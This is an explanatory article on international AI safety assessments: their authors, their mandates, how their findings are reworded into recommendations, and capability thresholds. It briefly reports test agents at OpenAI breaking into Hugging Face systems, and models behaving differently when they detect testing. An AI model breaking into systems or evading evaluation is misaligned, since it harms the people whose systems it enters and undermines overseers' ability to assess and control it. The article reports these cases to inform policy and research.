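# What international AI safety assessments tell governments: regulation that keeps pace, human oversight and common standards

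## The assessments, their authors and their mandates

International AI safety assessments are reviews in which scientists from many countries tell governments what the most advanced artificial intelligence can do, what could go wrong with it, and how much is known about preventing it. The main ones come from two sources. The International AI Safety Report is a series that grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) is a group of 40 experts whom the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

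These scientists make several points repeatedly. AI is improving faster than governments can make rules for it. The companies that build the systems also do much of the testing, and outsiders should have a larger role in it. Research into making AI safe and checking whether the rules are followed needs funding. People must be able to see what an AI system is doing and stop it. Countries need common standards, or each will measure something different.

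The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 1 July 2026, presents most of these points as observations, not as proposals for legislation. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and few organisations have paid for the harder tests that newer models require. Nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, and regulators in different parts of the world have no comparable standards for testing. The Panel's mandate obliges it to leave open what ministers should do about these problems.

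Governments want international assessments because most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, and so depend on products they can neither build nor inspect. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites figures for 2025 in which US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms accounted for 91% of notable models.

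### Some terms

Both bodies write mainly about general-purpose AI, which can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. An example is a chatbot that can draft a letter, fix a spreadsheet formula and suggest what a rash might be. Task-specific AI does one job. For example, the UN Panel reports that eye-screening software has helped to check more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness.

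A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable in existence at a given time. ("Model" here means the trained program itself. A "system" is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as a chat window, a web browser or a filter.) Models can lose this status quickly as newer ones overtake them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions intended to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, so a model that led at the start and did not improve was far behind by the end.

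An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with tools, often with little supervision. If asked about trains to Lyon, an ordinary chatbot will list some, but an agent with a browser and a payment card may compare the fares, buy a ticket and put the trip in the calendar. This matters a good deal for safety, because an agent may spend money on a mistake that a person might have caught in a chatbot's answer.

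A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm from an AI system. For the travel agent just described, one safeguard would be a rule that it must ask its owner before spending more than 50 euros.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or whether people can stop it from doing something. To measure a tendency, a tester might give the travel agent a hundred bookings under the 50-euro rule and count how often it overspends. To measure a capability, the tester would tell the agent to find a way round the rule and see whether it could. An agent that never overspends in the first test might do so easily in the second.

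### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The leaders who attended wanted a common body of evidence on which to base decisions about general-purpose AI. The UK government records in *International AI Safety Report* (2024) that it commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair a report that would provide this evidence. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the next summit in Seoul. The first full report, to which roughly a hundred experts contributed, followed in January 2025.

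In October 2025 the team published a first "key update", on capabilities and their implications for risk. The team explained in an opinion piece, quoted in the news site Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, that the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report" to keep up with. Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) followed a month later and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

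The second full International AI Safety Report (2026), still the latest edition, came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before governments were to discuss it at a summit in India. It runs to about 220 pages. Over 100 experts wrote it or advised on it, including a writing team of just over 30. The secretariat was split between the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

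Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe these members as nominees of "over 30 countries and international organisations". The February 2026 list has 29 countries, plus the European Union, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. The second key update, published three months earlier, listed 30 countries. The February list includes China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. However, several of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts.

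The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage alongside the more dramatic dangers. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to what they call emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left the broader concerns to others, naming the UN Panel in particular. They sort the remaining risks into three kinds. The first is malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks or making biological weapons. The second is malfunction, which includes both ordinary unreliability and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The third is systemic risk, which includes effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. A long final part covers how developers and governments manage these risks.

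The series has a mandate only to inform policy and makes no specific policy recommendations. The writing team had full discretion over the contents. Members of the advisory panel do not endorse any regulatory approach by sitting on it, so a government that nominated an adviser has not agreed to anything in the text, even if the report is described as having the backing of thirty countries.

### The UN Panel

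The UN Panel was created through a more formal process. In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that committed them to creating a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025, by resolution 79/325, and appointed its members in February 2026 for three-year terms.

Its 40 members come from all five of the UN's regional groups. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and no other country has more than one. *Putting humans at the centre* (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026), an article for the UN's news service, lists academia, business, civil society, government and the technical community among the members' backgrounds. They include specialists in ethics, policy and children's lives online as well as in the technology itself. Bengio is co-chair here too, with Maria Ressa, a journalist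 from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

Members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries, and all 40 have formally promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The UN provides a secretariat, but according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), UN officials neither direct the scientific work nor review or approve the findings. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body, supported the first report financially, and the UN Panel acknowledges that it could not have done its work without them.

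The UN Panel has to cover the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as the risks, whereas Bengio's other team narrowed its subject. The July report has sections on health, schools, farming, labour markets, human rights, culture and child safety. It includes harms that don't involve frontier capabilities. For example, translation software working in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia that developers have neglected, has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about intravenous insecticides, an error that could kill a patient.

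The General Assembly set one hard limit in resolution 79/325, which confines the UN Panel to the non-military domain. This excludes autonomous weapons, and the UN Panel takes the exclusion to cover military aspects of chemical and biological misuse as well. The International AI Safety Report does not list such an exclusion in its scope, and it discusses biological and chemical weapons at some length, but it has no chapter on military AI. The two assessments therefore offer governments very little guidance on AI in war.

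The UN Panel reports to governments through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The first report was timed for that meeting, which is why its title includes the word "preliminary". The members had first met in March, and they wrote the text in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The UN Panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

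The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) can issue thematic briefs on urgent matters between its annual reports. The first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September 2026 as an advance version that UN editors had not yet reviewed. It is about an incident that summer in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Panel has also named possible subjects for later briefs, including child safety, the environment, and whether existing AI governance instruments work.

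Like the International AI Safety Report, the UN Panel must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Both may give governments evidence for a decision but may not tell them which decision to take. For example, the Panel's members could report that no independent body checks a certain kind of test, and describe how aviation regulators handle a similar problem, but could not tell a parliament to set up an inspectorate. Lennon and Mohamed state that the Panel will not set rules or enforce standards.

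### How separate the two assessments are

Agreement between the two bodies should be treated with some caution as confirmation because, despite their different sponsors and procedures, they share people and sources. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Bernhard Schölkopf, a German specialist in machine learning, and Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian computer scientist, sit on the UN Panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The UN Panel cites that report as its source when it writes that assurance of safety rests largely on the goodwill of developers and when it describes the difficulty of having to regulate before the evidence is in.

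The claims may still be right. Members of the UN Panel were free to object, and the published text suggests that they broadly agreed on these points. But when the same message appears in both assessments, it mostly reflects one interpretation of one body of research, endorsed by a second and more varied group of scientists. The evidence itself is in the underlying studies.

### Groups that do make recommendations

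Other international bodies work under no rule against prescribing, and people often quote them in the same breath as the two assessments.

The UN Secretary-General set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 to propose ways of governing AI internationally. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. One of its recommendations was an international scientific panel on AI, which helped lead to the creation of the UN Panel. The UN Panel is not allowed to make recommendations itself.

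The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which also began in October 2023, are meetings between senior scientists from China and Western countries. Participants sign joint statements calling for specific measures, such as "red lines" that no AI system should cross. No government has given the dialogues a mandate, and the statements represent only the views of the people who sign them.

The Singapore Consensus is narrower, with recommendations on what to study and fund but not on legislation. It came out of a scientific conference that Singapore organised in April 2025, and it sets out the problems in AI safety research that the participants think most urgent. A new edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed a second conference in May 2026 and takes account of the spread of AI agents since the first.

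Politicians are freer still to make demands. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in November 2026 that safety measures must keep pace with the technology. He called for an international framework with independent oversight and spoke in favour of comparable assessments and common terminology, the Emirati news agency WAM reported in *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He presented several of the recurring messages as demands, backed by the authority of his office instead of a review of the literature.

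| Body | Who writes | Source of the mandate | Scope | May it recommend policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent team under Yoshua Bengio | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | No |
| UN Panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | General Assembly resolution 79/325, 2025 | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | No |
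| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Experts whom the Secretary-General chose | UN Secretary-General, 2023 | International governance of AI | Yes |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The scientists who sign each statement | None from governments | Severe risks from advanced AI | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus | Participants in conferences in Singapore | Singapore, as organiser, 2025 and 2026 | Technical research on AI safety | Only on research priorities |

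## How evidence becomes a message to governments

The rules forbid both the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel from telling governments what to do, but journalists and officials often cite them as if they had done so. This happens partly because of how the two teams write and check their texts, and partly because press officers, reporters and politicians shorten the sentences after publication.

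### Who chooses the writers

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) is a short document that sets out the rules for the International AI Safety Report. It covered the first report and its interim version, and called for a review of the rules before any later edition. In July 2025, with the second edition under way, the UK government still presented it as the rules for the series.

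Under the rules, the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, appoints the writers and senior advisers and makes the final decision on scope and wording. Governments choose only the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on drafts.

Bengio, the chair, has publicly warned of catastrophe, so readers may worry that he picked people who agree with him. The list of contributors that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 only partly supports this. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who shares Bengio's alarm, but also Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who argues that AI is best understood as a normal technology. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. The list does not include Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and scorns the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

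At the UN, governments help choose who writes the report but have no say over the draft. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, adds that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates beforehand. After their appointment, the members elected their own co-chairs.

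### What counts as evidence

Both teams summarise other people's research and run no experiments of their own, so their findings depend heavily on which sources they accept. The rules for the International AI Safety Report allow "high-quality" sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for peer review, but they do not define "high-quality". They also require writers to acknowledge the limits of the evidence and be open about contributors' interests.

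The UN report shows how much depends on the writers' judgement. Its references include journal articles, but also preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed), company policies and news stories. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, citing only a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The Panel also describes a health assistant that was 93% accurate at first-line triage, compared with 85% for a foreign competitor. The source is a trade-magazine article about a product from SberHealth, a Russian company that the Panel does not name.

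Both figures may be right. But a minister who reads "AI developers" will probably imagine a figure for the whole industry.

According to the UN Panel, government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. An assessment that summarises published work has the same limit, and selecting the evidence carefully cannot remove it.

### Who comments on the draft

Outside specialists read early drafts of the chapters of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. A combined draft then went to the government nominees, the senior advisers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers incorporated comments "where appropriate", and the nominees gave only technical feedback.

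Five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the text, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Alan Turing Institute, also had people in the writing team. The companies commented on descriptions of their own products and practices, which is a good way to catch factual errors but also gives them a chance to soften criticism. The published list of reviewers doesn't show which comments changed the text.

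The UN Panel had much less time, with three months for drafting. Its description of that period mentions no round of outside review and says wider consultation with external experts comes after publication.

The haste may explain some slips in the July report. In the main text, the UN Panel writes that automated laboratories have collected data more than ten times faster in the search for new materials. The executive summary changes this to a tenfold increase in the speed of discovery, but a laboratory can produce ten times as much data without finding ten times as many useful materials. Similarly, according to the main text, roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary gives the figure as "over 60%" and the year as 1945, and omits that the figure is for the United States. Both changes made a claim broader or stronger before any journalist reported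 it.

### Who has the last word

Under the British rulebook, Bengio and the secretariat try to get the government nominees to agree. If they fail, Bengio decides. The nominees then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The UN Panel has no such arbiter. Its members share responsibility for a text that represents "a broad consensus among its members", but under its disclaimer no member is expected to endorse every point. The disclaimer describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

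The UN Panel reports disagreements in the research. For example, it presents both a forecast that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years and a scenario in which output rises tenfold. But it does not report how its own members divided. When it writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, a reader cannot tell whether all 40 members would endorse that statement or only 25.

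The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), submitted before the UN Panel existed, suggested a different design. An Advisory Council could amend the wording by a two-thirds vote on each change, with notes of dissenting opinions. Readers would then have known how much support a contested sentence had. However, the amending power was meant to encourage "political buy-in", and a council that can rewrite findings for political reasons can also weaken them.

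Disclaimers of this kind are common when many people sign one text. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) attached a similar one to a paper about international AI assessments. The UN report's disclaimer still means that nobody should quote a single sentence from the report as the view of 40 scientists.

### How "could" became "needed"

The message that countries need common standards is a good one to follow from start to finish, because its wording changes several times.

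The case for common standards begins with observations that such standards are missing. The UN Panel reports that developers define their own risk thresholds without standardised evaluation or outside verification. Citing the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly statistical report, it adds that jurisdictions have no comparable evaluation standards. Researchers who test AI agents also have trouble reproducing one another's results. These observations don't measure what happens when countries share standards. In its list of evidence gaps, the UN Panel acknowledges that evidence on whether governance instruments work in practice "remains thin".

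The next step is an inference. In its summary of security risks, the UN Panel writes that rapid international action on shared standards "could mitigate risks" by avoiding a race to the bottom. A company that spends three months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to cut the tests short. If the same standard applies to both, neither gains by cutting them short. This argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it, so "could" is about the right word.

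Elsewhere in the same report, the UN Panel uses stronger wording and does call for standards. In the section on AI science, it writes that the slow progress of evaluation and governance creates "an urgent need for standards". In the section on agents, it writes that evaluation standards need to be developed alongside deployment, not afterwards.

On the day of publication, the UN's own news service ran an explainer, *AI explained*. In it, Dickinson writes that the report "finds" that common standards "are needed", along with stronger outside testing and more cooperation between countries, to make sure that AI stays safe and accountable. The explainer drops the "could" and uses "finds", which presents a judgement as a result. It also changes the purpose from mitigating risks to ensuring safety. This last change is the most misleading, since a standard may well reduce a risk and still leave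 a system unsafe.

The final step is to make a recommendation, which politicians may do openly. António Guterres did so when he called for comparable assessments and common terminology. He was speaking for himself as Secretary-General, as he is entitled to, but a listener could easily think the scientists had asked for the same thing.

Sometimes evidence becomes a recommendation only in a summary. IISD, a think tank that follows sustainable development policy, wrote of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that "the report recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk. The report itself states that it makes no specific policy recommendations. Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible, because using several safeguards at once is engineering advice and doesn't call for legislation. But an official who reads only the summary will learn that an international report has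 made a recommendation.

The publisher's own press release described the 2026 International AI Safety Report as "backed by" the panel of government nominees. According to the report, the panel only provided technical feedback.

### Findings, needs and recommendations

These statements fall into three kinds. A finding, such as "regulators have no comparable standards", describes the world and can be false. A stated need, such as "there is a need for comparable standards", also depends on a goal, in this case getting results that can be compared. A recommendation, such as "governments should adopt comparable standards", also specifies who should act.

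The table applies this to the five recurring messages. The words in quotation marks are exact, and the two entries for Guterres are paraphrases.

| Message | Who | Wording | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Bengio and colleagues | "evidence on their risks is slow to emerge" | Finding |
| Pace | UN Panel | "Evaluation methods and governance frameworks are not keeping pace" | Finding |
| Pace | António Guterres | Safety measures must keep pace with the technology | Recommendation |
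| Testing | Bengio and colleagues | "Reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct" | Finding |
| Testing | UN Panel | "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill" | Finding |
| Research | UN Panel | "few actors have invested sufficiently in AI measurement" | Finding, with a judgement in "sufficiently" |
| Research | Ashwini Vaishnaw, Indian minister, in a foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report | Evidence gaps "must be addressed alongside innovation" | Stated need |
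| Oversight | UN Panel | "Human oversight is not operationalized as a measurable requirement" | Finding |
| Oversight | UN Panel | A need for "operationalizing human oversight as a measurable objective" | Stated need |
| Standards | UN Panel | "no comparable evaluation standards" | Finding |
| Standards | UN Panel | "an urgent need for standards" | Stated need |
| Standards | António Guterres | Assessments should be comparable and terminology common | Recommendation |

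The UN Panel generally states needs without saying who should meet them. It writes that there is a need for standards, but not who should set them, by when or at whose expense. This lets it keep to its mandate while making its opinion fairly clear. It also leaves the difficult part to governments, which may all agree on the need and then disagree about who should pay.

A few passages go further and give advice. The UN Panel writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which clearly reads as advice to legislate. It also calls a platform based at the United Nations "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. That may be good advice, but the United Nations created the panel, and the report is intended for a UN forum.

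The forewords to the International AI Safety Report can also mislead readers, because the rule against recommendations applies to the scientists but not to the politicians who introduce their work. Vaishnaw's "must" appears in a foreword he wrote as a minister in the government hosting the next summit.

### What agreement between the two assessments proves

Besides Bengio and the two scientists who contributed to both, the assessments have links on the governments' side. The UK government's July 2025 list of nominees includes Balaraman Ravindran for India and Amandeep Gill for the UN. Ravindran is now a member of the UN Panel, and Gill coordinates its secretariat.

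The UN Panel also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report at least seven times, and its bibliography lists the report twice, as if it were two sources. The citations support statements about AI's results in mathematics, the dilemma of acting before the evidence is in, the weakness of existing governance instruments and the misuse of models that anyone can download. When the two assessments agree on these points, the UN Panel is partly repeating what Bengio's other team wrote five months earlier.

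This does not apply equally to all five messages. The UN Panel cites the AI Index on standards, and a legal commentary on the European Union's AI Act for its finding that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. These points therefore have at least some separate support, though the quality varies. The Panel's only reference for its statement that methods of retaining control over highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped" is a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. The paper is older than today's chatbots, so while it can show that the problem has existed for years, it can't show that the problem is still unsolved.

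The pool of specialists is also small. Stephen Casper helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and the UN Panel cites his paper on auditors' access to AI models. The Panel's advice on where to place human reviewers comes from a paper that one of its members, Qinghua Lu, co-wrote. Such overlap is normal in a young field, where people who know a subject well enough to assess it have usually published on it.

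The UN Panel's wider membership helps because specialists in education, health and children's rights are well placed to catch mistakes that a team of AI researchers would miss. But they can't supply evidence that the underlying studies lack.

The overlap hardly matters for some messages. Anyone can check that developers write their own risk thresholds by reading the developers' documents, so that fact would be just as solid if only one assessment had reported it. Judgements, such as whether governance is moving dangerously slowly, depend more on agreement between assessments, so that agreement deserves more suspicion.

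### Which governments support the assessments

The United States did not back the 2026 International AI Safety Report. In July 2025 the UK government still listed an American nominee, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. By February 2026 the list no longer included the United States, though the other 29 countries remained. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not give a journalist a reason when asked, so it is unclear whether officials objected to the contents or to international reports in general.

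It is easy to exaggerate what the United States withheld, since the 29 countries that stayed have only lent their names to the process.

The American position on the UN Panel is clearer. The United States asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday reported the result as 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from the UN's information centre in Brussels (UNRIC), describes the American objection as "mandate overreach".

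The two abstaining countries did not necessarily share the American view. Ukraine was concerned that the Russian nominee had ties to state institutions, according to Particle.news.

The vote was about who should sit on the UN Panel. It took place before the members had met and more than four months before they published anything, so it was not a judgement on their findings. It was also separate from the August 2025 session at which the Assembly set up the UN Panel. The United States cast the only vote against a resolution that day, but the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that the resolution concerned cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

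A week after the vote on the members, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios stated the general policy at the AI summit in New Delhi: "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as objecting to "bureaucracies and centralised control". A scientific panel does not govern, but a government that expects international assessment to lead to international rules has a reason to oppose the assessment too.

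This matters because about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States. American companies reviewed the International AI Safety Report and American scientists sit on the UN Panel, so both assessments still have access to American expertise. But they lack the support of the US government, which has the most direct legal power over the leading developers.

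### Objections to the assessments

The UN Panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", so its report is not an obvious example of the complaint that writing by consensus blunts warnings. Writing by committee does more visible damage to consistency. The Panel concludes that most of the governance instruments needed already exist and that the question is how to apply them, but a few pages earlier it writes that institutions built to oversee older kinds of AI do not fit AI agents. A reader can reconcile these statements with some effort, but ministers could quote the report to support either doing nothing new or creating a new regulator.

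Delay is a more serious problem. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 in a year. If the trend continues, a figure that was right at publication will be too low by that factor when the next annual edition comes out.

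Bengio's team now publishes updates between its main reports, and the UN Panel issues short briefs. Both shorten the delay, but working faster can lead to mistakes, as the slips in the UN Panel's three-month report suggest. A reasonable compromise is to use the annual reports for explanations of how a risk arises, which go out of date slowly, and to look up the latest capability measurements separately.

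Another objection is that talk of losing control of AI draws attention away from harm that is already happening, though some people fear the reverse. Those who object can point to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as subjects. Those who fear the reverse can point to the UN Panel's assessment, which covers so many subjects that loss of control shares some 45 pages with crop forecasts, AI toys and teacher training.

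One reply is that the two teams have divided the work. Some risks at the frontier are also well documented, including the scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent that the International AI Safety Report covers. Still, the division only works for governments that read both teams' work. A ministry with one official assigned to AI may read a single summary, and its picture of the dangers will depend on which one it reads.

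The last objection is to the comparison with climate science. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace used the example of climate change to argue that a shared, science-based understanding of reality is an important first step towards collective action. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate research since 1988.

The comparison with the IPCC fails in several ways. Member governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which slows the process but makes it awkward for them to dispute the result later. No government approves the text of either AI assessment. A full cycle of IPCC reports takes five to seven years, by which time most of the AI models in a comparable study would be obsolete. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative added that an AI panel has to cover a broader range of issues than any traditional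 scientific panel, and gave this as one reason to settle disputes by voting.

The evidence is also different. Climate scientists can put their own instruments on a glacier without changing how fast it melts. Much of the evidence about AI, however, belongs to the companies being assessed, and some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. An AI panel could copy every IPCC procedure and still know less about AI than the IPCC knows about climate, unless governments or companies gave independent scientists much better access to the models.

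## Keeping rules in step with capabilities

A government that wants to regulate the most capable AI models must choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may arrive too late. Both assessments call this the evidence dilemma.

The assessments describe the dangers of acting early and of waiting slightly differently. The first full International AI Safety Report, which the UK government published in January 2025, says that early measures may turn out "ineffective or unnecessary". If governments wait, however, a sudden jump in capabilities may find society unprepared, or even make the harm impossible to prevent. A year later, Bengio and colleagues saw a greater danger in acting early, warning that it could entrench measures that don't work or even do harm. In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions only the danger of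 waiting, which is that the evidence may come too late to use.

### Two delays

The dilemma combines two delays. The evidence lag is the time between a model gaining an ability and researchers finding out what that ability means for safety. The legislative lag is the time between that finding and a rule taking effect.

The evidence lag affected the 2025 report itself. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced early results for a model called o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note at the front with the new scores, but could not say how o3 would perform in real work, because there was no public information about that. The UN Panel has the same difficulty. It cites results in which AI agents beat human researchers at engineering tasks of up to two hours but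 do worse on eight-hour ones, then warns that these figures are a lower bound, because models have improved since the study came out.

The European Union's AI Act is the obvious example of legislation lagging behind AI capabilities. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use, with strict duties for uses such as recruitment and policing, but had no chapter on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add duties for such models while negotiations were already under way.

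Research funding shortens the evidence lag but not the legislative lag. Without enough evidence, even a parliament that could pass a law in a week would have to guess what to put in it.

### How far capabilities move while a law is in preparation

The UN Panel's estimate that task length doubles every four to seven months is based on work by METR, a Californian non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models a set of software and research tasks, measures how long human experts take on each one, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In the chart that the UN Panel reproduces, this length doubled every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months from October 2024. A separate index that combines about 40 tests also rose faster after April 2024, at 15.3 points a year, up from 8.1.

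If task length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months. Suppose a law takes 24 months from first draft to application, which is quick for a major law. In that time, task length grows 64-fold if it doubles every four months (six doublings), and about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months (about 3.4 doublings).

METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives an even shorter doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The table shows how much difference the choice of doubling time makes.

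| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth over 24 months | A 30-minute task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | about 290-fold | about 147 hours |
| 4 months | UN Panel, fast end | 64-fold | 32 hours |
| 4.6 months | UN Panel's chart, since October 2024 | about 37-fold | about 19 hours |
| 6.6 months | UN Panel's chart, before October 2024 | about 12-fold | about 6 hours |
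| 7 months | UN Panel, slow end | about 11-fold | about 5 hours |

A single row is not a reliable basis for planning. In March 2026 METR revised its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that anything above 16 hours was unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Since then the best models have been beyond the range METR can measure reliably, so its measurements can't show whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed.

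The length of the tasks a model can complete is also a poor measure of danger. The measure covers software and research work, and it is based on a success rate of 50%. A bank would not use an agent that fails half the time, but a criminal who can run it a hundred times might still find it useful. A model that answers one short question about a pathogen may do more harm than one that spends a day tidying a database. The danger also depends on who has access to the model, what it is connected to and which safeguards surround it.

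Danger can rise even when capability stays the same. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Legislators can therefore use a 64-fold growth in task length to judge how outdated a bill's assumptions may be by the time it applies, but not to conclude that the risk is 64 times greater.

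### Capability thresholds

One way to handle the dilemma is to agree on the response before agreeing on the risk. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability that triggers stated safeguards. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply those safeguards if tests show that a model has reached the threshold. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a novice make a biological weapon can still accept an expensive safeguard that applies only if a model gains that ability.

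To apply that threshold, the developer first works out how a person with little training might try to make such a weapon, and at which steps most people would fail. Testers then measure how much the model helps with those steps. Because tests are imprecise and models may improve between them, some developers set an alert level a little below the real threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer either investigates further or acts as though the model had crossed the threshold. In Bengio and colleagues' example, the developer must then protect the model better against theft, restrict how people can use it and monitor use in real time. Finally, it assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model.

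Anthropic did roughly this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its tests neither established nor ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping novices with such weapons, so the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Several other developers made similar decisions that year. This is probably the best evidence that if-then commitments can work, since the companies took on the burden of stricter safeguards even though their test results were ambiguous. However, they still released the models, and a result that required a company to give up a product would test its commitment more severely.

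The UK government's 2025 edition distinguishes if-then commitments from rules that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Under an if-then commitment, a developer with no worrying test result may go ahead, whereas the stricter rules would make it wait until it had shown that its model was safe. Those rules protect better against dangers nobody has thought to test for, but they could keep harmless models off the market while researchers disagree about what counts as proof.

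Most capability thresholds are in safety frameworks, documents in which developers state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish such frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The table gives the strictest level in six of these frameworks, as listed in the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.).

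| Developer | Strictest level | What the developer says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical | Halt further development until safeguards meet a set standard |
| Meta | Critical | Stop development |
| Naver | High risk | Not deploy the system |
| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | Not deploy publicly without appropriate safeguards |
| Microsoft | High or critical | Carry out further review and add safeguards |
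| NVIDIA | Level 5 | Have an independent committee approve a detailed risk assessment |

The example of an independent committee for NVIDIA is the company's own AI ethics committee.

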